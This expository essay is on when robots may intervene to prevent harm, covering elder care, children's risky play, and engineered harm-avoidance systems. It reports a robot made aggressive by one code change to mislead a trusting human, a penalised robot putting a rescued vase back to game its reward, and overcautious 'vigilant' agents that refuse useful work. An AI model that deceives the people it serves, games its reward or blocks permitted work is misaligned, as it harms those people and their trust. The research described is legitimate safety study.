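The order is only approximate. Holding a man's arm for five seconds is more forceful than talking to him, but it may interfere with his life much less than a lecture every morning until spring. Lying isn't in the table because it isn't a mild option. If the robot falsely tells the grandfather that the council has closed the path, it uses no force, but it takes the decision away from him as surely as the bolt does, and he can't object.

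The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call this kind of rearranging a *nudge*, a change in how choices are presented that predictably affects behaviour without ruling anything out. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings and GPS as nudges. Some nudges, though, work best when nobody notices them. The boots by the door are harmless because the grandfather can see them and knows what they are for.

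Persuasion has a limit too. *On Liberty* permits it freely, but Mill was thinking of friends and neighbours, who don't stay with a person all day as a robot can. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what residents, relatives and others wanted from a robot that reminds people about therapy sessions. One relative said that it "should motivate but not decide". Every group agreed that a resident could refuse, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident first.

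A robot can wear down someone's independence without using force. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe how a robot that constantly anticipates people's needs can lead them to defer to it and lose confidence and skills. They also worry about robots that put the needs they infer above the preferences people state. These problems are hard to detect because the behaviour that causes them often scores well on measures such as compliance or efficiency. If the robot talks the grandfather out of his walk every morning in January, he may be too stiff and nervous to go in March, even though its records for the winter would show that he never fell and that it never locked the door.

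### Doubtful capacity

Using the table requires knowing whether the grandfather can make the decision, and often nobody is sure. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than normal ageing would explain. Many of these people can still make most of their own decisions. If a robot treated the diagnosis as a reason to keep people indoors on icy days, it would confine about a fifth of the older population.

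It is better to ask whether the person understands the particular decision. A man who can't manage his investments may still understand that ice is slippery and that his hip is bad. The robot can ask him where he is going, what the path is like and how he would get help. If he answers sensibly, a missed birthday or a muddled bank statement is no reason to keep him in. If he can't answer, the robot has grounds to delay him and fetch someone who knows him.

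Dementia makes this harder, because capacity can change from one day to the next. Suppose the grandfather has dementia and heads for the cliff at three in the morning, believing he is late for a job he left twenty years ago. He isn't really choosing the risk, because he doesn't know where he is going. Both Mill's principles and Conly's would allow the robot to keep him from the edge. Even so, the robot needn't start with the bolt, since it could walk beside him, steer him round the garden and wake his daughter. Ghosh and colleagues accept that carers of people with dementia may sometimes have to override a decision for safety, but they hold that good care still promotes as much autonomy as possible.

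While he is well, the grandfather could also say how he wants the robot to treat him later. He might let it stop him at night but not by day, or tell his daughter but not his doctor. Some later interventions would then be ones he had asked for. This wouldn't settle every case, because he may want something different five years later, and following his earlier instructions could then mean holding him at the door against his current wishes.

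Manufacturers have little official guidance on when a robot may stop an adult from taking a chosen risk. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues reviewed 248 publications for *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) and noted that nobody had yet developed relevant standards for using social robots in care settings.

Among adults who understand the danger they face, a robot has the best reason to use force on one who intends suicide. If the grandfather says that he is going to the cliff to end his life, it no longer matters whether he knows the path is icy. A soft paternalist can still justify holding him back for a while, because despair or illness may be distorting his judgement and nobody can tell at the door whether they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument based on what people would agree to in advance. Since we know that we are all liable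 to depression, we might all accept a short intervention to check for it and try to treat it.

A household robot has to stay with the man, keep him safe for the minutes or hours until people can reach him, and tell them truthfully what he said. It doesn't have to resolve the dispute between soft and hard paternalists, which arises later, if his wish to die proves to be settled and clear-headed.

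## Do people learn enough from small harms to justify allowing them?

Unlike a competent adult, a six-year-old can't simply claim the right to take a risk that teaches her nothing. If a robot lets her fall on the gravel path, its designer will probably defend the graze as a lesson. The designer is then claiming that the fall will improve her skill or judgement enough to spare her worse injuries later, and that no safer way of teaching her would work as well.

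To test both claims directly, researchers would have to divide children at random into three groups. Robots would catch the children in one group whenever they stumbled, let those in the second fall, and coach those in the third on soft ground. The researchers would then count broken bones for ten years. Nobody has done this, so the available evidence is less direct.

### Children at play

Psychologists use the term *risky play* for thrilling play in which a child might get hurt, such as climbing trees, running fast or play-fighting. In *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* (2015), Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues reviewed 18 studies with about 50,000 participants. They concluded that adults should encourage risky play, although they rated most of the evidence as very low in quality.

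The benefit they found most often was physical activity. In one randomised trial with 221 children aged five to seven, some schools put out tyres and milk crates to play with and held a two-hour session for parents and staff on the value of taking risks. Children at those schools gained about 1.8 minutes a day of moderate or vigorous activity at break time, compared with children at other schools. This benefit is small and doesn't require anyone to get hurt, so a robot that let the girl run and caught her every time she fell would preserve it.

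Risky play may also be less dangerous than it looks. Another study in the review found 57 playground fractures among 25,782 pupils over a school year. Taller equipment did not lead to more fractures or worse ones, and 58 per cent of the fractures came from falls of about a metre and a half or less. However, children may spend more time on low equipment, and the study didn't test whether climbing taught them to avoid falls.

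The evidence on learning is still thin. Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues (2026), in *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years*, reviewed 74 studies, and only two of them had figures on injuries or on *risk competence*, the ability to judge and handle danger:

- In a survey covering 862 young children, those who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries. The difference was small among children with good self-control.
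- In an experiment with 76 children aged four to six, those who took part in a programme of risky play got better at spotting risks on a computer. Observers saw no improvement in how they handled risks in the playground. The researchers did not assign children to the programme at random.

Neither result supports the designer's defence very well, but the survey does not refute it either, because a child could have more scrapes at five and fewer fractures at twelve.

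Most of the evidence that people learn from small harms comes from interviews. In 12 studies, parents and other carers described occasional minor injuries as useful lessons. A Norwegian preschool teacher said that children have to find out that a fall "wasn't such a big deal", or they will eventually have a serious one. But carers can't know how a child would have turned out without the injuries, and those who have decided to allow risky play have a motive to believe that it works.

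Ramsden and colleagues think it plausible that minor injuries build risk competence, which then prevents serious injuries, but note that nobody has directly tested the whole sequence. In *Virtual Risk Management* (2023), Sandseter, Sando and colleagues plan to use virtual reality, where a child can misjudge a danger without getting hurt, to study how risk-taking affects Norwegian primary school children.

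### Falls without a penalty

Toddlers who are learning to walk fall about 17 times an hour. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes infants who rarely cry after a fall, go back to playing within two seconds and don't avoid the place where they fell. If pain were an important part of how they learn, we might expect them to become more careful after falling.

Nobody can ethically make babies fall harder to test whether they would learn faster, so Ossmy and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot. They trained it to walk along paths that real infants had taken and deducted a penalty from its score after each fall. The penalty ranged from zero to 100 times the standard value. Across 12,500 simulations, the robot walked farthest after training with no penalty and least far after training with the largest one. The advantage of a low penalty was greater on unfamiliar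 paths. Training without a penalty also produced the best results on a final test that deducted points for falling.

The experiment separates two things that a graze combines, a failed attempt and the hurt that follows it. The robot needed the attempts but learned best without the extra punishment. However, a deduction in a computer program is not pain, and a simulated robot can't become frightened of walking. Falling also took up the robot's time, even when there was no penalty. If children learn similarly, the girl should run on the gravel, but it would be better if her falls didn't hurt.

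A painless fall can also teach caution. In another experiment described by Ossmy and colleagues, infants repeatedly fell into a soft foam pit with clear visual markings. They learned to touch the foam first, to hesitate before crossing and sometimes to go around it. This is evidence against the claim that no safer method teaches as well as a small harm, at least for dangers that a child can see and meet several times.

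### Mistakes in lessons

There are better experiments on learning from mistakes in classrooms and at computers. But a wrong answer about fractions doesn't injure anyone, and the teacher can correct it a minute later. These experiments can show whether people learn from failing, but not whether they learn from getting hurt.

One teaching method, *productive failure*, has students try a problem before anyone explains how to solve it. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found that students who tried the problem first did moderately better than those who got the explanation first.

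The advantage has limits that matter for a six-year-old on gravel. Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education* reports that second and fifth graders did not benefit as older students did, and that explaining first worked equally well for teaching procedures. The method also includes an explanation, which a robot that silently watches a child fall does not give.

An AI model that supplies every answer is a little like a robot that catches every fall, and several recent trials tested how people perform once the help is removed. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. Those who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the others during practice, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it.

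Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar drawback among programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Anthropic, an AI company, reports in its own account of the trial that the 52 participants averaged 50 per cent on a quiz if they had worked with AI and 67 per cent if they hadn't. This is a large gap, about three quarters of a standard deviation, and it was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that they learned to find faults by fixing those errors themselves.

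That is the closest any of these trials comes to showing that removing errors removes learning, but it is only a hypothesis. The highest quiz scores, averaging 86 per cent, came from two programmers who had the AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Two people are too few to prove it, but errors may matter less for learning than the thinking they usually force people to do.

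The mathematics trial has a similar complication. The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, and many students copied what it wrote (Dolan 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*). Some of them may have done badly because they practised wrong methods, not because they made too few mistakes of their own to learn from.

A third group in that trial used a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice scores were 127 per cent higher than those of students with only textbooks and notes, and their exam scores were about the same. For this kind of lesson, students could make fewer mistakes in practice and still learn as much.

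Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In their first experiment, people who used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded participants who solved too few practice problems, which probably removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, corrected for this and found a smaller gap: 71 per cent for people who had used the assistant and 77 per cent for those who had not, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

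In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

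Help can even increase learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed half of the groups to use AI. Students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for the few who had it write for them.

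Both groups spent about the same time learning in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference from other results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. The studies are consistent if help reduces learning only when it replaces the learner's own attempt. A robot that runs beside the girl with a hand out takes away much less of her practice than one that carries her along the path.

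### Which harms can teach?

A small harm can be a useful lesson only if the person recovers from it, can see what caused it, and has a chance to try again. Even then, the person may not learn from it.

The robot has to apply the condition about recovery to the worst realistic outcome, not just the most likely one. Brussoni and colleagues describe a long debate over whether to prevent minor injuries at all. People who want to prevent every injury argue that nobody can tell beforehand whether a fall will end in a bruise or a head injury. That is a good argument for catching a child at the top of stone steps, but it is weaker on flat gravel, particularly if the robot can see how the child is falling and still has time to protect her head.

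A child can see the cause only if they can notice the danger and understand it. Researchers on risky play call such a danger a *risk*, and call one that a child can't recognise or manage a *hazard*. A high branch is a risk, and a rotten branch that looks sound is a hazard. If the rotten branch breaks, the girl may draw an unhelpful lesson, such as that she is bad at climbing or that all trees are dangerous.

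The graze passes all three tests, and so does the boy's finger in the kitchen drawer if the drawer is light. Hot oil fails because the burns could be permanent. Slow poisoning fails too, since a toddler who swallows flakes of old lead paint feels nothing at the time, can't connect the paint with the damage, and may never fully recover. A first overdose fails because it can kill someone before they can make a better decision. In such cases, a robot can't justify letting a child get hurt by saying that the child will learn.

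A child may be able to learn from a harm that happens to someone else. Ramsden and colleagues quote the head of a New Zealand primary school where a rolling tyre knocked a child over. The head said that everyone "knew to look" afterwards, so the other children learned by watching. Similarly, the girl on the gravel may have a brother who has already scraped his knees, and she could learn from his fall.

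### If the robot is always there

The strongest objection to letting the girl fall is that a robot could prevent the later injury as well. A parent lets a child take small tumbles partly because the parent won't be there in ten years. If the robot will still be there, the girl doesn't need to learn how gravel behaves, and the graze has no benefit to justify it.

Close protection seems to prevent injuries while it lasts. Brussoni and colleagues cite research linking more direct supervision to fewer injuries in children up to the age of ten. In the earlier calculation about the apple tree, allowing the climb was the better choice only because practice made a serious fall later less likely, and that advantage disappears if a robot catches every later fall.

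But on the same invented figures, stopping the climb would be safer only if the robot prevented more than nine in ten of the later serious falls. It might manage that in the garden. It can't prevent falls while it is charging, under repair or at home when she is at school, and she will probably do some of her climbing where no robot can follow.

Constant protection could also leave people in more danger when the robot is absent. In the fraction experiments, after a session of only ten to fifteen minutes, people who lost their AI assistant did worse than people who had never had one. Nobody knows whether the same holds for balance and climbing. If it does, a girl whose robot has always caught her could be in more danger when it breaks down than a neighbour who never had one.

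A child who has never tested a branch will also find it hard to tell when the robot has misjudged one. Bastani and colleagues worry about lost skills partly because AI models make errors and their users have to check the results.

These replies become weaker as robots improve. Someone who expects near-perfect robots needs a different reason to let a child learn, and the obvious one is that competence is valuable in itself. Ramsden and colleagues quote a researcher's description of Sam, a four-year-old in Norway who struggled slowly up a thin tree to about two metres off the ground, then told himself, "I really did dare that!" A guarantee that he would never fall wouldn't have given him that sense of having dared.

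People give up some skills without much regret, and most adults are content to let someone else shoe a horse. The ability to get around confidently is harder to give up, because a person who can't do it alone needs a helper everywhere they go. A designer would have to count this ability separately from harm, as with the pleasure of the grandfather's walk.

However, Sam didn't fall, so his story supports allowing the climb more than it supports allowing an injury. If competence is what matters, the robot should protect his chance to try, but that doesn't make an injury desirable.

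### Leaving the attempt to the child

The robot has more choices than stopping the girl or ignoring her. At a Canadian forest kindergarten in the review by Ramsden and colleagues, children who want to climb a tree make sure an adult is nearby and watching. They check the ground for anything that might hurt them if they fell, and wiggle the low branches to see whether they will hold. A robot could take the adult's role, clearing away the broken glass hidden under the leaves and letting the girl test the branches herself.

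On the gravel, the robot could run just behind her and let her stumble. If she is about to hit her head, it catches her. Otherwise it might slow the fall enough for her to land on her hands and knees. She still learns that she took the bend too fast, but her scrapes are milder.

Trying to soften falls can increase injuries. Brussoni and colleagues cite evidence that rubber playground surfaces lead to more fractures than bark does. A robot's help could also mislead a child. If it slows every fall without her noticing, she may run just as fast when the robot isn't there. She should know when the robot is helping, and it should help less as her running improves.

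The robot can also choose when to speak. The classroom studies suggest offering a hint before an answer and letting her try before explaining, although they involved older learners and different skills. After a tumble, the robot could ask where her foot slipped before pointing out the loose stones. If she has fallen at the same bend three times and still takes it at full speed, she isn't learning much from the grazes, and the robot may as well catch her.

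## How have engineers built a duty to prevent harm into robots?

To catch a child who trips, a robot has to predict the fall, compare its possible responses, and act in time. From the 1990s onwards, several researchers wrote programs that did part of this job, using Asimov's First Law as their model. These programs came before language models began to control robots, so the programmers had to define by hand everything that counted as harm. This makes the designs easy to inspect, because whether a robot may accept a small harm to prevent a larger one depends on a few numbers or a line of logic.

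### A planner that avoids doing damage

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted to stop a program from carrying out an order in a harmful way. In one of their examples, somebody tells a software agent to free up disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

Their agent was a planner, a program that works out a whole sequence of actions before it takes the first one. They gave it two kinds of constraint:

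- *Dont-disturb* means that the agent must never make a certain condition false, at any step of the plan. This constraint outranks orders, as the First Law does.
- *Restore* means that the agent may make the condition false along the way but must make it true again by the end. An agent might decompress some old mail to search it, for example, and then compress it again. If an order conflicts with a restore constraint, the order wins.

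To protect the files, a user could give the agent a dont-disturb constraint with the condition that every file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. Suppose the planner is considering whether to delete a file called paper.tex:

1. It compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint. The file will no longer be on the disk, so the condition will be false unless there is a copy on tape.
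2. It checks whether the conflict is real. There would be no conflict if the file had already been missing at the start, or if the deletion had this effect only in circumstances that the agent could avoid. Neither is true here.
3. It looks for a way to keep the condition true despite the deletion, and finds that it can copy the file to tape first.
4. If it couldn't make a copy, it would reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If there were none, it would refuse the order.

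The agent has to avoid new violations, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. If the constraint is that nobody else can read a user's files, and other people could already read one file when the agent got its order, the agent may leave that file readable.

This keeps the rules from contradicting each other, though it may look like a loophole. A robot can't obey both "keep the window open" and "keep the window shut", but if these are dont-disturb constraints, it can obey both by leaving the window as it found it. A robot that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, just as it satisfies the injury clause. A duty to put things right would remove this guarantee, and the robot could then face the kind of deadlock that the First Law creates over the needle.

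Weld and Etzioni also made the simplifying assumptions, usual in planning research at the time, that the agent knew everything relevant about the world and that nothing changed unless the agent changed it. The inaction clause almost never applies in such a world, because no child trips and no pan slides unless the robot causes it.

Dont-disturb doesn't distinguish small harms from large ones, so a robot with a constraint against breaking the girl's skin could never vaccinate her. A designer might put harms that heal under restore and lasting ones under dont-disturb. The robot could then give the injection but could never scald her. But since orders outrank restore constraints, anyone could order the robot to bruise her and leave the bruise untreated.

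Weld and Etzioni recognised that some irreversible losses are reasonable. They observed that making an omelette means breaking eggs, and that the question is how many. They suggested a third constraint, telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but warned that the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the one that used the least. They had avoided giving the agent a full ranking of outcomes for a similar reason. A robot that followed the minimising reading would have the same difficulty, since it would have to find the least harmful option, not just an acceptable one.

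### Protecting people from themselves

To address the inaction clause, Weld and Etzioni called an agent *vigilant* if it prevents a person from harming herself. They noted that computers already did this in a primitive way by requiring a user to confirm that she wanted to delete all her files.

They also suggested adding a name to each constraint. A constraint marked "self" would cover only the agent's own actions. If it were marked "Sam", the agent would also try to stop Sam from violating it and would clean up after him, and if it were marked "everyone", the agent would do this for everybody. This goes much further than the question about deleting files, which leaves the decision with the user.

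They expected three problems:

- The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so its tidying might undo their work. It also can't tell when they have finished, and might clear up while they are still busy.
- People would find vigilance "extremely annoying".
- An agent that doesn't know everything about the world might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers that it could prevent.

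The last problem is the same as that of James Moor's roaming robot. The other two concern the wishes of the person the agent is protecting, and solving one wouldn't solve the other. A robot that understood exactly why the grandfather likes the cliff path could still annoy him by questioning him about it every morning.

### A robot that simulates what happens next

Twenty years later, researchers in Bristol and Berlin built a robot that carried out rescues. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave it a *consequence engine*, a simulator in which the robot tries out its possible actions before choosing one. The engine repeats the same steps every half a second:

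1. It takes about 30 actions that the robot could perform next, such as moving to various points nearby.
2. It simulates up to ten seconds of each action, including what the person will do in that time.
3. It scores the danger to the robot and to the person separately. In the basic version, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into a hole.
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the lowest score for the person.

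In the worked example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot turns right and collides with the person because a collision would harm them less than a fall. Winfield and colleagues thought this rule matched the First Law remarkably well, but it does so only if the robot may break the injury clause to satisfy the inaction clause, a permission that Asimov's wording doesn't include. Both the collision and the fall are breaches on the absolute reading, while on the minimising reading the robot must collide with the person.

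The verdict also depends on scores that the engineers chose, though later researchers tried to define harm mathematically. If the hole were a puddle with a score of 2, the robot would let the person step in it under the same rule, since bumping into them would be worse. But if the robot could steer the person away without touching them, it would do so even for a puddle, because the rule sets no minimum below which the robot can ignore a harm.

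A robot with this rule would therefore catch the girl every time she stumbled on the gravel. Like the robot that stops every climb of the apple tree, it would give no weight to anything she might learn from a fall, because the simulation ends after ten seconds.

### Sixteen, three and fourteen

For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and another played the human. The hole was a square area that existed only in software, and the "human" couldn't detect it. They replaced the three basic scores with a smoother scoring function.

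In trials with one human stand-in, the rescuer succeeded every time. The stand-in was programmed to avoid collisions and turned away when the rescuer came close, so the rescuer never had to choose between hurting someone and letting them fall. The trials showed that a simple robot can predict a danger and prevent it, but the collision in the table never occurred.

Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

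The robot had enough time to save at least one of the two robots in danger. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield explained that it sometimes dithered. It would start towards one, detect the other almost immediately and change course, which left too little time to reach either. The successes depended a lot on chance, since small differences in when and where the robots started could make one rescue look more urgent.

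The researchers deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they wanted to see how the robot handled a balanced dilemma, and because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. That is a good reason not to program, say, a preference for children over adults, but a weaker reason to let the robot keep switching between the two people in danger, which is worse for both. An engineer could make it pick one of them unpredictably and stick to the choice, like Asimov's robot, without deciding whose life matters more.

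A later design from the same laboratory switched to a new action only if that action scored at least 0.2 better than the next best one. This was meant to stop the robot from reacting to tiny differences, but the published trials involved only one person in danger. Winfield (2016), in *Could we make a moral machine?*, also showed a video in which an "indecisive robot" managed to save both people.

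### What the engineers could prove

Trials show only what a robot did when it was tested. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used *model checking*, in which software checks whether a statement about a program is true in every possible run. To keep the number of runs finite, they rebuilt the two-person trial as a simulation on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

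Dennis and colleagues proved three things:

- The robot always reached its own destination.
- If a human was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that human never fell in.
- The consequence engine selected an action that would let a human fall only if every other action would too.

It was impossible to prove that nobody ever fell, because although the first human was always safe, the second fell into the hole about 72 per cent of the time. The robot first moved to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its destination. The rule allowed this because nobody was in danger yet. When the second human then approached the hole, it lay between that human and the robot.

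The robot followed its rule at every step and still ended up where it couldn't help. Its engine simulated only one action at a time, so it couldn't detect that a harmless move might leave it with no good options later. It isn't clear whether the inaction clause forbids that first move. If it does, a household robot should consider the risk before going to the garage to recharge while a toddler is near the paddling pool. But a robot that tried to guard against every danger that might arise while it was elsewhere would never leave the toddler's side, which is close to the endless watching that Weld and Etzioni feared.

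Dennis and colleagues also listed what their rules couldn't express. The program put every outcome for humans ahead of every outcome for the robot, so it couldn't accept a mildly bad outcome for a human to prevent a very bad one for the robot. For example, it couldn't let a robot come slightly too close to somebody to avoid its own destruction. Taken literally, this priority would make a robot wreck itself to save someone from a stubbed toe. The program also treated an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, and someone had to set the priorities beforehand.

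Among humans, the program added up the scores to harm as few people as possible. Like the minimising reading, this method would favour shoving the neighbour in front of the oil. Proving that the program follows the method correctly would not make the shove more acceptable.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), two of the researchers, looked back at this work in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* and explained how a program can follow its rules correctly and still fail. They had expected a simulated smart home to evacuate people in a fire. It was dark, so the house had to turn on the lights for people to see their way out.

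The program followed the *principle of double effect*, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. Among other conditions, the principle forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. This made having the lights on a bad effect, and it was also the means by which people would escape. The program therefore ruled out turning on the lights, and the house was not evacuated.

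The program would not make a trivial sacrifice to prevent a disaster. Nobody had intended this, and the designers missed it even though they were experts who had written the model themselves. Dennis and Fisher therefore argued that asking people to approve a robot's values in advance is not enough, because people may approve a rule without realising what follows from it.

The same principle would stop Winfield's robot from colliding with a person to keep them out of the hole, because the collision is a harm and is also the means of preventing the fall. So two reasonable-looking programs, both meant to protect people, differ on whether a robot may do a small harm to prevent a large one.

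The researchers who built the house couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher came to favour treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights rather than a means to the evacuation. This would get people out of the house, but it shows how much the principle's verdict depends on the way a programmer describes an event. If the harm of an injection is the pain, it is only a side effect, since a painless needle would protect the girl just as well. But the puncture is the means of getting the vaccine into her arm, so the principle forbids the injection if the puncture counts as the harm.

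### Orders, ignorance and the person's wishes

Winfield's first rescue robot had no information about what the person wanted. It assumed that they would keep moving in a straight line and that falling would be bad for them.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, took some account of wishes. They programmed a walking humanoid robot to follow all three of Asimov's laws, again with a second robot playing the human. The robot preferred to obey the human's orders, but only while the human was safe enough. It calculated safety from the distance *d*, in metres, between the place where the human would end up and the source of danger:

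*safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))*

This formula gives a value close to 1 far from the danger and close to 0 right beside it. The robot dropped the human's order from its calculation if the predicted safety was 0.75 or less, which means the human was about to end up within 36 centimetres of the danger.

In one trial, the human told the robot to go to one place and then walked towards a danger somewhere else. The robot first blocked the human's path and then went where it had been told. The First Law requires this, and it seems harmless here because the order had nothing to do with the danger. The harder case is an order to keep away, like the engineer's in *Runaround*. The robot could not have received such an order, because it recognised only two sentences, "Go to location A" and "Go to location B".

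A successor tackled the limits of a veto. Winfield had described his consequence engine as a governor that vetoes bad actions, and wrote on Robohub that "it tells it what not to do". A veto is enough for the injury clause. But in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues pointed out that it is not enough for the inaction clause, because a rescue may not be among the actions the robot is considering. The first rescuer had avoided this problem by simulating moves to points all over the area around the hole, which would be impractical in most real places.

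Their robot could plan a rescue itself. If all its planned tasks left the human heading for danger, a separate part of the program generated three points where the robot could intercept the human. The robot chose among them by Asimov's laws, with some extra rules for when the options were closely matched. For example, if the human was still far from the danger, the robot preferred a point it could reach early, in case its predictions were slightly wrong.

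The program treated every human as unaware of which objects were dangerous, like the man on Mill's unsafe bridge. Blocking a person's path is easy to defend if they are unaware of the danger. But the grandfather knows about the ice on the cliff path, and this robot would block him just as it would block a stranger who didn't know. Bremner and colleagues named free will, privacy and dignity among the things that matter for robots in homes and hospitals, but they used Asimov's laws for their demonstration, and those laws mention none of these.

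### One line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the only danger was losing a game. Two buttons lay on the floor, one that earned a reward when pressed and one that brought a penalty. The robot had information about which was which, but the human (again played by a second robot) did not. The robot waved its arms and pointed to the correct button if the human headed for the wrong one, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the correct one.

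Most players would welcome this mild intervention, but the robot's help still depended on the assumption that the player wanted to win. If the grandfather were losing on purpose so that his granddaughter could enjoy winning, a robot like this would keep pointing out his mistakes.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of the program, the one that determined how desirable each action was.

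| Version | What the robot tries to achieve | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The best result for the human | Points to the right button if the human is going to the wrong one |
| Competitive | The best result for itself | Goes to the right button, even if it blocks the human |
| Aggressive | The worst result for the human | Points to the wrong button if the human is going to the right one |

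Putting a minus sign in front of the human's score was enough to make the robot aggressive. To protect people, a robot has to predict what they will do and work out what would be bad for them, and somebody could use the same predictions to hurt them. The aggressive robot also exploited trust, since the human in the experiment always followed its suggestions.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in bad behaviour for profit, a user or engineer could choose the wrong settings, or a hacker could change the rules. They thought hacking was the most serious risk, and imagined someone turning a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encryption would help but might not stop a determined attacker. They concluded that these risks raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots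 at all. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

The experiment shows how easily someone who can already edit the program could corrupt it, but not how likely anyone is to gain that access. Leaving out the inaction clause wouldn't remove the danger. Even a robot that only avoids injuring people has to predict where they will walk, and a hacker could use those predictions to make it run into them. But such a robot doesn't need information about which button people hope to press or whose advice they trust, so a hacker would have less information to misuse.

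## Can the limits on intervention be written as a formula?

Winfield's rescue robot could protect people only from dangers that its engineers had scored by hand. A general formula might cover dangers that nobody had listed, and might also determine when a robot should leave people alone. Researchers have tried to write one in four ways: penalising robots for disturbing their surroundings, measuring harm against what would otherwise have happened, deriving rules from experts' verdicts, and having robots preserve people's options.

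### Penalties for side effects

A robot that has to cross a room quickly may walk straight through a vase, because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Its designer can't list everything that matters, but can subtract a general penalty for disturbing things:

*total reward = reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline*

The *baseline* is the course of events against which the designer measures the robot's effect, and the number β sets how heavily the robot is penalised for a disturbance. With a suitable β, the robot goes round the vase, which takes only a little longer, but it still breaks eggs when somebody asks for an omelette.

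In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measured deviation by calculating how much harder it is to reach each possible situation from the present state than from the baseline, and then averaging the losses. Breaking a hundred vases therefore receives a larger penalty than breaking one.

One experiment tested several baselines in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, and the robot's only task is to reach a certain square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish.

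The most obvious baseline is the state of the restaurant at the start, when nobody had eaten the dish. Suppose ten situations were possible then, and the dish was uneaten in five of them. Once the diner eats, those five are out of reach, so the deviation is 5/10 and the robot receives a penalty of half of β for something the diner did. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and in the trials it did. A robot with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time, so the penalty made the robot interfere more.

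The other natural baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The diner would have eaten the dish anyway, so allowing it counts as zero deviation and the robot doesn't intervene. The starting-state baseline works like an inaction clause that covers every lasting change, including changes people want. The do-nothing baseline is closer to an injury clause because it covers only changes the robot makes.

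But the do-nothing baseline can give a robot a reason to undo its own rescue. In a second test, the robot earned a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. With some versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A robot that earned a reward for pulling a toddler out of a paddling pool could have a similar reason to put him back.

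Krakovna and colleagues avoided this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, its safety is part of the new baseline, so the robot gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

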